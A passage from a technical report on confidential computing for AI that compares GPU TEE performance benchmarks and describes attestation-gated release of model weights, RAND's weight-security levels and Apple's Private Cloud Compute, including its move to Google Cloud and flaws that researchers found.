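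Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in showing that the technology adds little overhead. They assumed it was secure, and they described data in GPU memory as encrypted, which conflicts with the findings of Gu and colleagues. But they also published their unfavourable results, in enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic.

They trace the slowdown to two sources. The processor sends the GPU a command for every operation, and each command now passes through an encrypted channel. When a model is spread over several GPUs, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange.

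### A worked example: one decode step

A language model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Each decode step consists of many short operations.

Submitting one operation to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds (µs) in normal mode and 15.7 µs in confidential mode, about 12 µs more. To measure the effect on a whole step, Asad and Grunseid wrote a program that imitates a 36-layer model answering eight requests at once. Each step needs about 181 submissions.

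| How the processor submits the work | Normal step | Confidential step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| The whole step as one recorded graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

Their rule is that the extra time equals the number of submissions multiplied by 12 µs. For the first row, that gives:

- Predicted: 181 × 12 µs ≈ 2,170 µs, or about 2.2 milliseconds (ms)
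- Measured: 6,358 − 2,644 = 3,714 µs, or about 3.7 ms

The rule therefore leaves about 1.5 ms, or 40% of the slowdown, unexplained. Asad and Grunseid don't break down this remainder, but they advise treating 12 µs as a minimum. They measured about 31 µs per submission when all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential group. The slowdown in this test works out at 20.5 µs per submission, but the test used a single GPU, so the eight-GPU figure doesn't directly explain it.

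Lost overlap between the processor's work and the GPU's probably accounts for part of the rest. In normal mode, the processor can submit the next operations while the GPU is still working, which hides most of the submission time. In confidential mode, 181 submissions at 15.7 µs each take 2.8 ms, longer than the GPU's own work. But even with no overlap, the submissions and the GPU's work would total only 5.4 ms, almost 1 ms less than the measured step.

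A CUDA graph is a recording of a sequence of GPU operations that the processor can start with a single command. Putting the entire step in one graph avoids the delay of starting each operation separately and cuts the extra time from 3.7 ms to 0.09 ms, as the second row of the table shows.

Real serving software rarely reduces submissions this far. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, splits each step into pieces and still makes about 185 submissions per step. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight simultaneous requests, confidential mode cut its throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. This equals an extra 2.28 ms per step, close to the 2.2 ms that the rule predicts. Asad and Grunseid treat the match as confirmation, but the rule's prediction was 40% too low for their own test program, so it is useful only as a rough estimate.

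The overhead per step is mostly fixed, so it matters less when each step does more work. Asad and Grunseid expect the loss in the vLLM test to shrink towards 15% at the batch sizes that busy services use.

### Why stock software loses a third of its speed

The worst slowdowns occur when serving programs try to save time by starting the next step on the GPU while they are still copying the previous token back to the CPU. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, and the GPU sits idle in the meantime.

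Asad and Grunseid measured this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on an unmodified version of SGLang, another open-source serving program. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell 39%, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. A patch that moves the waiting to a separate worker thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, which is about normal.

On a patched server running a 72-billion-parameter model, most losses were around 1% or less, and the worst was 6.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 39%, because a larger model takes longer over each step, so fixed delays slow it proportionally less.

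Yin and Wang work for Phala, which also has a commercial interest in confidential computing. They found losses of 13 to 27% on a B300 with vLLM. They agree that copies back to the processor have to stop blocking the program, but disagree about the underlying cause. They rule out the overhead of submitting operations and blame small copies from the processor to the GPU, which took 44 times as long in confidential mode.

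Their own experiments leave some doubt about this. Combining the small copies or reusing their memory barely helped, but changing the schedule did help, so the copies may have been slow mainly because they were waiting behind other transfers. The two teams also used different models and software versions, so both could be right about their own systems.

In confidential mode, turning off vLLM's overlapping schedule raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, closing 57% of the gap to the 4,522 reached without confidential mode. In a busier test, a worker-thread patch raised confidential throughput to 5,518 tokens per second, which is 92% of the 6,020 reached without confidential mode. The patch closed about half of the gap, though Yin and Wang mistakenly describe it as recovering up to 92% of the gap. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs.

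Encrypted copying also makes a model slower to load. A single stream of transfers from the processor to a B300 dropped from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model in confidential mode with vLLM's default loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. With faster loading, the hospital could have a crashed server back in seconds rather than minutes.

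### The cost of encrypting traffic between GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. On four B200s, encryption slowed direct copies by 11 to 18%. It slowed short messages more, raising the typical delay from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. For the group exchanges that models rely on, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10%, but their measurements work out to 16% for one type (from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second) and 13% for another (from 149 to 130).

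How much of this a user notices depends on how the operator divides the model. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of every layer and must combine their results after each one, which creates a lot of traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid's main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output per request. The overhead was about 3% with the model split over eight GPUs and 1.5% with it split over four, which still gave 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

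These headline figures come from repeated runs. Single runs with identical settings on eight GPUs gave losses of 4.8% in one test and 1.1% in another, so small differences elsewhere in the paper mean little.

The loss is larger when answers are short, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss rose to 14.4%. A hospital has this kind of workload when it submits a long record and wants a brief suggestion. When Asad and Grunseid tested 32,000-token prompts with 256-token answers, the loss was 14.5% for a model that used tensor parallelism in its attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to each other). It was 1.9% for a different model that did not use tensor parallelism in those layers.

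GPUs exchange data throughout training. In confidential mode, a training step of a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer, and a step of a similarly sized model with a different design took 11% longer. With FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits to speed up arithmetic, the step took 24% longer, a result that the advertised range of 10 to 13% leaves out. Asad and Grunseid recommend a 16-bit format for confidential training.

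### How other benchmarks compare

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), by researchers at Mozilla's Anonym, reports tests on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. At a fixed request rate, the throughput gap was 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The paper calculates these gaps as a share of throughput in confidential mode. The losses are 15.0% and 17.5% when measured against normal throughput, as in the Blackwell study.

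Users would notice the longer delay before the answer starts more than the change in throughput. This delay grew by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. The larger model also reached its capacity limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 to 25% spare capacity. They did not measure which steps took the extra time, so their results are not evidence for or against the explanations above.

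Two other studies of Hopper GPUs reach very different figures. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) reports throughput losses of only 4 to 8% on H100s. Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 35 to 63% on an H200 running an 8-billion-parameter model. They also found 35 to 74% more time between tokens, which would correspond to a throughput loss of roughly 26 to 42%, so they too may have divided by the throughput in confidential mode. In both studies, the penalty shrinks as batches grow.

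NVIDIA's own test used B300s and a 397-billion-parameter model. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the number of requests and the length of the prompts, with the largest drop at 128 simultaneous requests with shorter prompts. The company advertises performance of up to 98% of normal, which is close to its best case. NVIDIA used patched versions of the serving software. It measured the delay before the first token but left it out of its published table.

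| Study | GPU | Software and model | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Stock SGLang, 8 billion parameters | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | Tuned SGLang, 229 billion | 1.5% or about 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Patched SGLang, 397 billion | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | vLLM, 26 to 35 billion | 13–27% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Serving software not named, 7 and 30 billion | 15.0% and 17.5% |
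| Chrapek | H100 | Llama 2 models | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | TensorRT-LLM, 8 billion | 35–63% as reported |

The lowest Blackwell figures come from large models on patched software, and the highest from small models. A newer GPU doesn't reduce the loss by itself. Yin and Wang ran the same workload on the B300 and on a slower Blackwell card, the RTX Pro 6000, and lost about 26% on the B300 but only about 10% on the slower card. The faster chip finishes its work sooner, but the delay at the boundary stays about the same, so it takes up a larger share of the total time. A hospital comparing providers should therefore ask for measurements with its own model and typical prompts, and check whether the serving software includes the patches.

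### Several GPUs, and the Rubin generation

The first software for the H100 allowed only one confidential GPU per CVM. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives a customer a whole group of connected GPUs. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed, so an attacker who could tap those links could read the data.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and supports up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine (CVM). A provider can also divide an eight-GPU B300 server among several customers, in groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two customers side by side, and each saw only its own two GPUs. Within one CVM, two GPUs exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. They did not run workloads on four or eight GPUs.

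They also found a gap in attestation. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the routes between the GPUs. A customer can verify the CVM and each GPU, but not this program or the routes it sets. The hospital therefore has to trust the host for the routing, which it would not have to do with a single GPU.

When a model spans several servers, GPUs in different servers normally send data to each other directly through the network card. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through both servers' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows communication.

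Trusted I/O, a newer technique, would remove the need for the staging buffer by letting the GPU read a CVM's private memory directly over an encrypted link. Intel and AMD have designed processor support for it. According to Gu and colleagues, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and the first pieces of Linux support arrived in February 2026.

NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the protected region to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The CPUs are NVIDIA's own, so the hospital would no longer have Intel or AMD as a separate root of trust for the CVM.

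Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) reported that the chips were in full production by March 2026, and Verdict's *Nvidia launches Rubin platform with six new chips targeting advanced AI* reported plans to deploy them in the second half of the year. In July, Roach (2026), in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, saw a rack running OpenAI workloads in an NVIDIA laboratory. So far, the evidence for the rack's confidential features comes from NVIDIA's announcements. None of the benchmarks above includes Rubin, which connects GPUs in larger groups, so encrypted traffic between GPUs could account for more of the performance overhead.

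### Rival accelerators

In a survey from early 2026, elsiejang1 found that NVIDIA's were the only chips used by the leading American AI companies with confidential computing built in:

- AMD's Instinct GPUs have no TEE of their own. They can join a CVM on an AMD processor through an encrypted link, so their protection depends on the processor.
- Google's TPUs have secure boot and a root of trust on the chip, but a Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that they did not support confidential computing.
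- Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips rely on the company's Nitro system, which isolates customers from one another and can attest the software that receives the weights.

NVIDIA's GPUs have an advantage over the Google and Amazon chips because they combine a firewall around GPU memory, an encrypted connection to the CVM and a signed report from the GPU itself. The survey lists the lack of hardware memory encryption as a weakness of the Google and Amazon chips, but according to the same survey, NVIDIA's GPUs don't encrypt their memory either.

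The difference matters most to companies that use several kinds of chip. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware. If it puts the same weights on all three, a thief can ignore the confidential GPUs and attack whichever machines have the weakest protection.

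## Releasing model weights only to verified machines: the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

A model company can store encrypted weights on a provider's disks, but some machine has to decrypt them before the model can run, and anyone who holds the key can obtain the model. In their 2025 paper, Anthropic and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) describe how to release the key only to a machine that has proved what software it is running.

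### Protecting the data and protecting the model

The paper treats keeping users' data secret and keeping the model secret as separate goals, and a service can meet one without the other. Suppose the hospital's encrypted connection ends at the provider's ordinary web server, which decrypts each record and passes it to the TEE. The weights are still protected, but the provider can read the records.

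If the hospital can't audit the software inside the TEE, it has to trust the model company as well as the provider. All parties should be able to inspect this software, so it is a generic loader that has no secrets of its own and can run many different models.

For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the developer might have no access to the weights. The developer could train the model inside a TEE, or destroy all unencrypted copies as soon as it encrypts the weights. Otherwise a thief could ignore the TEE and take an unencrypted copy left on the training servers.

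### What the provider has to guarantee

The design depends on the provider's hardware isolating the loader, measuring it correctly and keeping the attestation signing key secret. The provider can also restrict its own staff. These restrictions must cover the cloud service's administrative layer as well as logins to customers' virtual machines, because staff can use that layer to duplicate machines or change their security settings. Outsiders can rarely verify such restrictions. Amazon designed its Nitro system to rule out operator access, and the security company NCC Group reviewed Amazon's claim that it does.

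The protection also has to reach the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model. There are three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where software or hardware decrypts the weights | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator has a TEE and gets the key itself | Only inside the accelerator | An accelerator that can attest directly to the key service |
| A CPU TEE and an accelerator TEE share an encrypted channel | In the CPU's TEE, and again in the accelerator after re-encryption | Both TEEs |
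| An ordinary accelerator is attached to a CPU TEE | In the CPU's TEE | Nobody tapping the connection, which carries unencrypted data |

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use the shared channel. Anthropic also uses chips without confidential computing features, and its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a system that can work with them. A small trusted loader runs in its own virtual machine and appears to the rest of the serving software as a "virtual accelerator". The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which shows that several engineers have reviewed them. The rest of the serving software can change often, or even be compromised, without exposing the weights.

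In this version, Anthropic would still trust the host, which a TEE is supposed to keep out. Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so for now it would rely on its providers for physical security and for the hypervisor.

### How the key reaches the machine

The design encrypts the weights with a data key and encrypts the data key with a master key. The master key never leaves a key service, which uses it on request.

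1. Store. The model company puts the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage.
2. Start. The provider starts the loader in a TEE and gives it the encrypted files.
3. Attest. The loader creates a new key pair and obtains an attestation report that includes the public key.
4. Check. The loader sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the report against its policy.
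5. Release. If everything matches, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but cannot open it.
6. Decrypt. The loader recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

Suppose an administrator at the provider adds one line of code to the loader to save the decrypted weights to disk. The policy lists the hash 7be2…90fc, but the hardware now reports 41d9…c3a6 (both invented here). The key service refuses to release the decryption key, so the machine cannot decrypt the weights. Changing the hash in the report to match the policy would invalidate the report's signature.

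A harmless security update changes the hash too. The model company has to add the new version to the policy before installing it, or its own service won't start. It also has to remove old versions. If the policy still accepts a loader with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version, pass attestation and use the flaw to reach the weights.

The measurements also have to cover the right software. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI, the vendor behind the Blackwell benchmarks, describes a problem with CVMs that run many containers (separately packaged programs). The hardware measures only what the CVM loads at start-up, so all its containers share the same report, and one could request a key meant for another. Confidential AI therefore gives each workload its own identity, and its system withholds the key even from the approved program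 if someone starts it with different settings.

### Who controls the key service

Anyone who can edit the policy can get the weights without attacking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model company's administrator account at Amazon. The attacker can then find the encrypted weights in storage, grant themselves permission to decrypt them, and read them.

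The model company can place the key service in three locations:

- With the cloud provider that runs the model. This is the most convenient choice, but the provider could then bypass the policy and decrypt the weights.
- On a machine of its own. This keeps the provider away from the master key, but the company has to write secure software for storing keys and checking attestation reports, which is difficult.
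- Inside the TEE. The key then never leaves the protected region. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key held only in memory would be lost in a restart.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline until a server needs the weights. Anthropic is also exploring arrangements in which other organisations check the loader's code and run independent key servers.

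### What can still go wrong on a verified machine

An approved loader may have a bug that lets an attacker take control of it with a malicious input. The host is well placed to exploit such bugs because it carries all of the loader's network traffic and can pose as a server that the loader contacts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to start from an almost empty system and add only the libraries the loader needs.

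An attacker can also insert malicious code during the build process, in which case the company will measure the altered loader and approve it. At a 2016 security conference, researchers showed that tools for building SGX programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them. Where reproducible builds aren't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code.

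Attestation does not stop customers from copying a model through its ordinary outputs. In distillation, an attacker trains another model to imitate a large collection of the model's answers. In model extraction, the attacker tries to calculate the weights from the outputs. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the policy research organisation RAND (2024), includes both among 38 methods of stealing weights. It recommends limiting how much each account can ask, blocking suspicious query patterns and slightly altering the outputs, but considers such AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other measures.

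### Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data

RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to security-critical code. At higher levels of security, it also recommends a waiting period of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. If the same rule covered the key policy, one stolen administrator account would no longer be enough to change it.

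Another measure takes advantage of the weights' size. A model's answers are short and its weights are enormous, so a server with a slow outgoing connection can still be useful while making theft take years. RAND gives the example of a server on which researchers may run any code but which returns only 400 kilobytes per hour:

- In a year, 400 kB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 gigabytes can leave.
- A one-terabyte model with 16 bits per weight shrinks to 250 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and such copies still perform decently.
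- Stealing that copy would take 250 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 71 years.

RAND's alternative, a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each researcher, is much weaker. One researcher would need about 21 years to remove the smaller copy, but RAND suggests allowing up to 50 accounts, and someone who controlled them all would need five months. Together, the quotas would allow 600 gigabytes a year, far more than RAND's proposed total limit of 1% of the model's size (here 10 gigabytes). The server therefore needs a limit on its combined output as well as on each account.

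Such limits are harder to apply to a public service. For stronger security, RAND proposes that hardware restrict all outgoing data from a protected installation to about 5% of the model's size per year. For the one-terabyte model, that is 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 400 tokens of English text, per second. In the benchmarks described earlier, a single B300 running a much smaller model produced more than 4,000 tokens per second. A popular chatbot would need many separate installations to stay within the limit. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

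### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system at each level should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; keys in a key management system |
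| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies; interfaces that make copying difficult; two-person approval |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights in an isolated network or in tamper-resistant hardware that cannot output them |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although RAND judged it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

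For SL4, RAND sets three conditions on confidential computing. Measured against these, the system that Anthropic outlined in 2025 falls short:

- The TEE must resist physical attacks. Anthropic's plan leaves physical security to the provider. This is a serious gap, because the researchers behind TEE.fail used physical access to forge attestation reports, and a forged report could obtain the key.
- The TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights and store it nowhere else. Anthropic's plan uses a separate key server.
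- The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. Anthropic's signed and reviewed loader is designed to do this.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of what it would involve, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars.

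The draft design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only signed code and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and staff must carry larger amounts of data between facilities on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

According to the draft, current accelerators also fall short. Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the CPU's TEE, whereas an SL5 accelerator would have to block the host without relying on the CPU. Existing chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. Companies need to approach chip makers early because such features take years to develop.

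### What AI companies have said about their own security

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) are a separate scale from RAND's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company introduced its ASL-3 measures with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and that they include more than 100 security controls, such as two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data. The controls are aimed mainly at non-state attackers, which makes them closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL4.

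Anthropic later revised its safety policy. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version keeps the ASL-3 measures, requires protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. This is not a claim that Anthropic meets SL4. Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports each include an appendix on weight security. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks as the main reason for changes throughout the August report.

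Anthropic was still building its confidential inference system when it described the work in June 2025, and it said it was too early to predict which features would result. The developer Cohere has gone further with a product called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the product runs models in a CVM and uses Intel's attestation service so that customers can check the machine before sending data.

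Outside assessments are scarce. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that AI companies do not publicly state which RAND level they meet, and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Any company that allows this falls short of SL2, however well it protects its servers. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the SL5 draft, but the task force cautions that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

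Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, wants the US government to help close the gap and proposes, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a national programme to reach SL5. Even if that programme succeeded, a rival could steal the methods used to train a model. An employee could give away some of this knowledge in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out five separate levels for protecting it.

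## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: from its own chips to Google's data centres

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) uses attestation to protect the user's data rather than the model's weights. An iPhone, iPad or Mac checks a server before sending it a request. Apple launched the service in 2024 for Apple Intelligence features that need a larger model than a phone can run. Apple Intelligence is the company's set of AI tools.

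Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks her iPhone to summarise a long email about a patient. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple's devices send requests for summaries and suggested replies to PCC but do proofreading and rewriting themselves. In the versions they tested, the device chose where to process a request without telling the user and had no setting to keep everything local.

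Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called Apple's design exceptional but pointed out that homomorphic encryption could not yet handle models of this size, so the server has to read the email. Apple therefore had to limit what the server can do with it.

### The five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for the system. A node is a single PCC server.

| Requirement | What it rules out | How Apple enforces it |
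|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Keeping a request after answering it, even in a debugging log | The node deletes the data after replying, and a restart makes its disk unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Relying on promises, or on outside equipment that could record traffic | Requests stay encrypted until they reach a node, which runs only code that Apple has signed |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff logging in to fix a fault and seeing user data | Nodes have no remote login or debugging tools, and only pre-approved log fields can leave them |
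| Non-targetability | Singling out one person's requests | The equipment that routes requests cannot tell who sent them |
| Verifiable transparency | Running software that outsiders cannot inspect | Devices accept only software listed in a public log, and Apple publishes the software |

Several of these mechanisms depend on the Secure Enclave, a security processor built into Apple's chips. It holds the keys that decrypt requests and prevents other software from copying them. It also generates a new random key for the node's disk at every restart, so any data that a bug left there can no longer be read.

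Deletion still depends on software because, as Dittmar and colleagues explain, no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget what it has read. The word "stateless" also has a broader meaning than it once did. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company documents, recorded the topics in Apple's PCC Security Guide, which include an agent for longer conversations that keeps limited state between requests.

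Non-targetability is the most unusual requirement. Most TEE makers don't promise protection against physical attacks, but Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with access to a node might extract data from it, and aims to stop that attacker from choosing whose data to get.

### One request from phone to server

1. Get tokens. The doctor's phone identifies itself to Apple once and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this with a separate service for a batch of one-time tokens, which later show that it may use PCC.
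2. Find servers. The phone asks a load balancer, which distributes work among the nodes, for some that are likely to be free. The load balancer doesn't know who is asking.
3. Check them. The phone verifies each node's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware, and its attestation. It then confirms that the node's measurements match a release in the transparency log.
4. Encrypt. The phone encrypts the email and the long-lived token with a key, and encrypts that key only to the nodes that passed.
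5. Send. The message goes through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the message. Apple's gateway sees a one-time token but not the address.
6. Answer. A node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

Apple has to recognise its own tokens without knowing which phone it gave them to. It does this with blind signatures, based on the RSA signature scheme. Leaving out some formatting, the phone hides a token m by multiplying it by a random number r raised to Apple's public exponent e. Apple signs the result with its private exponent d, and all the arithmetic is modulo a public number n:

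- The phone sends m × rᵉ.
- Apple returns (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r.
- The phone divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

Apple never saw m, so it can't connect the token to the phone when the token comes back.

The choice of nodes adds another obstacle, which Apple calls target diffusion. Suppose the fleet has 10,000 nodes, an attacker controls one of them, and each phone encrypts its request for 20 nodes chosen at random (these figures are invented). The attacker's node can then open 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%, of requests, and the attacker can't arrange for the doctor's to be among them. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could include the bad node in every set, but the node would then appear far more often than chance would predict, which Apple says outsiders can detect by auditing the selection statistically.

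The relay hides the doctor's IP address only if its operator and Apple don't pool their records. It can't hide names in the email. The guide also describes nodes that check other nodes' attestations on a device's behalf, so her phone may not check every machine involved.

### The move to Google Cloud

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers. The two companies had built a new generation of Apple's models using the technology behind Google's Gemini. The most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools, needed NVIDIA GPUs. On a standard test of general knowledge, Dittmar and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro Preview 16.7 to 22.8% ahead of Apple's previous server model.

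InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who argues that Apple depended on Google's models and had to find a way to use them without abandoning its privacy claims. Apple still runs PCC on its own chips too.

The new nodes combine CVMs on Intel processors with Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Google's Titan chip checks the server's firmware and start-up. Apple still approves all PCC software, and its devices refuse anything else. A test version of iOS 27 asked for permission before using Google Cloud, according to Khaleej Times' *iOS 27 beta reveals new privacy feature for Apple Intelligence* (2026).

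Apple designs the processor and writes the operating system for its own servers. When a request runs in Google's data centres, the doctor also has to trust Intel, NVIDIA and Google, along with their firmware and suppliers.

### What Apple added to confidential computing

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company does not rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks from outside a CVM.

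**An attested host.** Apple includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base and requires attestation for them, which an ordinary CVM deployment does not. An attacker who knew of a vulnerability in TDX would also have to get unapproved code onto the host or find a flaw in the approved code. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Google and Apple developed open-source host software for this purpose, so that outsiders can inspect it. Host attestation could in principle close the gap that Yin and Wang found in NVIDIA's attestation, where customers could not verify the host program that sets the routes between GPUs, but Apple's announcement doesn't mention that program.

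Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Attestation normally shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. Someone who used a physical attack such as TEE.fail to extract the signing key from a genuine processor at home could therefore pose as a cloud server. The ledger should expose a machine that isn't in the fleet, but it offers less protection against someone who tampers with a listed machine inside Google's building. In its announcement, Apple doesn't explain who checks a node against the ledger, or when.

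**Two roots of trust.** If a compromised component could leak user data, its software attestation has to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Someone who stole Intel's signing key would still need to compromise another vendor's root of trust before a phone accepted a fake node. This protects against forged reports but not against flaws in the hardware's isolation, since a confidential virtual machine whose memory leaks can still produce two valid reports.

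**Keys in a separate CVM.** The software that reads incoming requests is the easiest part for an outsider to attack, because anyone can send it malicious input. Apple therefore keeps the attested keys in a separate CVM that receives no outside input. An attacker who took over the inference software might read the requests it was handling, but couldn't copy the keys and use them elsewhere. Apple also restarts shared inference software at short intervals, which limits how long an intruder can stay.

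### What outsiders can check

Researchers can download each release of the version that runs on Apple's chips and compare it with the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment that runs the node software, with minor changes, on a Mac. Apple has also published the source code of some security-critical components and offers up to $1 million for serious flaws.

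This openness has limits. Dittmar and colleagues note that the builds are not reproducible. Researchers have to study machine code from which Apple has removed the function names. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, and during that time phones may trust a program that no outsider has examined.

The hardware is harder to inspect. Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple commissions quarterly audits of this process. The latest report on Apple's July 2026 list covers the year to 30 April 2026, before the move to Google. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI service itself.

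An approved program could still misuse the data it reads. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, examined this risk for Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends raw camera data to PCC to establish that a real iPhone took a photo. In their simulation, two programs on the approved list passed the same checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one also kept a gradient, the numbers used to adjust a model's weights during training.

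A gradient can reveal the image it was computed from. In a simple layer, each output is w·x + b, where x is the image, w the weights and b a constant. The gradient for w is δx and the gradient for b is δ, so dividing the first by the second gives x. Husain and Nguyen recovered each value of a 64 × 64 image to within 6 × 10⁻⁸. The gradient took up about 48 KB, the same as the image's 12,288 colour values at 4 bytes each.

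The experiment didn't run on PCC, and it is not evidence that Apple learns from photos. On PCC, Apple would have to publish the program that kept the gradient, so researchers could find it. The node would also lose the gradient at its next restart unless the program had a way to send it out. But the phone's check would not stop such a program, so the doctor depends on researchers reading the software and on Apple not approving a bad release.

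### Flaws that researchers found

Dittmar and colleagues tested the token system by altering tokens on their own devices. They found several differences between Apple's documentation and its live service:

- PCC accepted tokens taken from another device, although Apple's documentation said that it checked whether a one-time token came from the accompanying long-lived one.
- It accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times.
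- It didn't check the signature on the long-lived token, although the published source code contains that check.

These gaps mainly weaken Apple's controls on abuse. The third is also troubling because someone who read only the source code would have concluded that the check was active.

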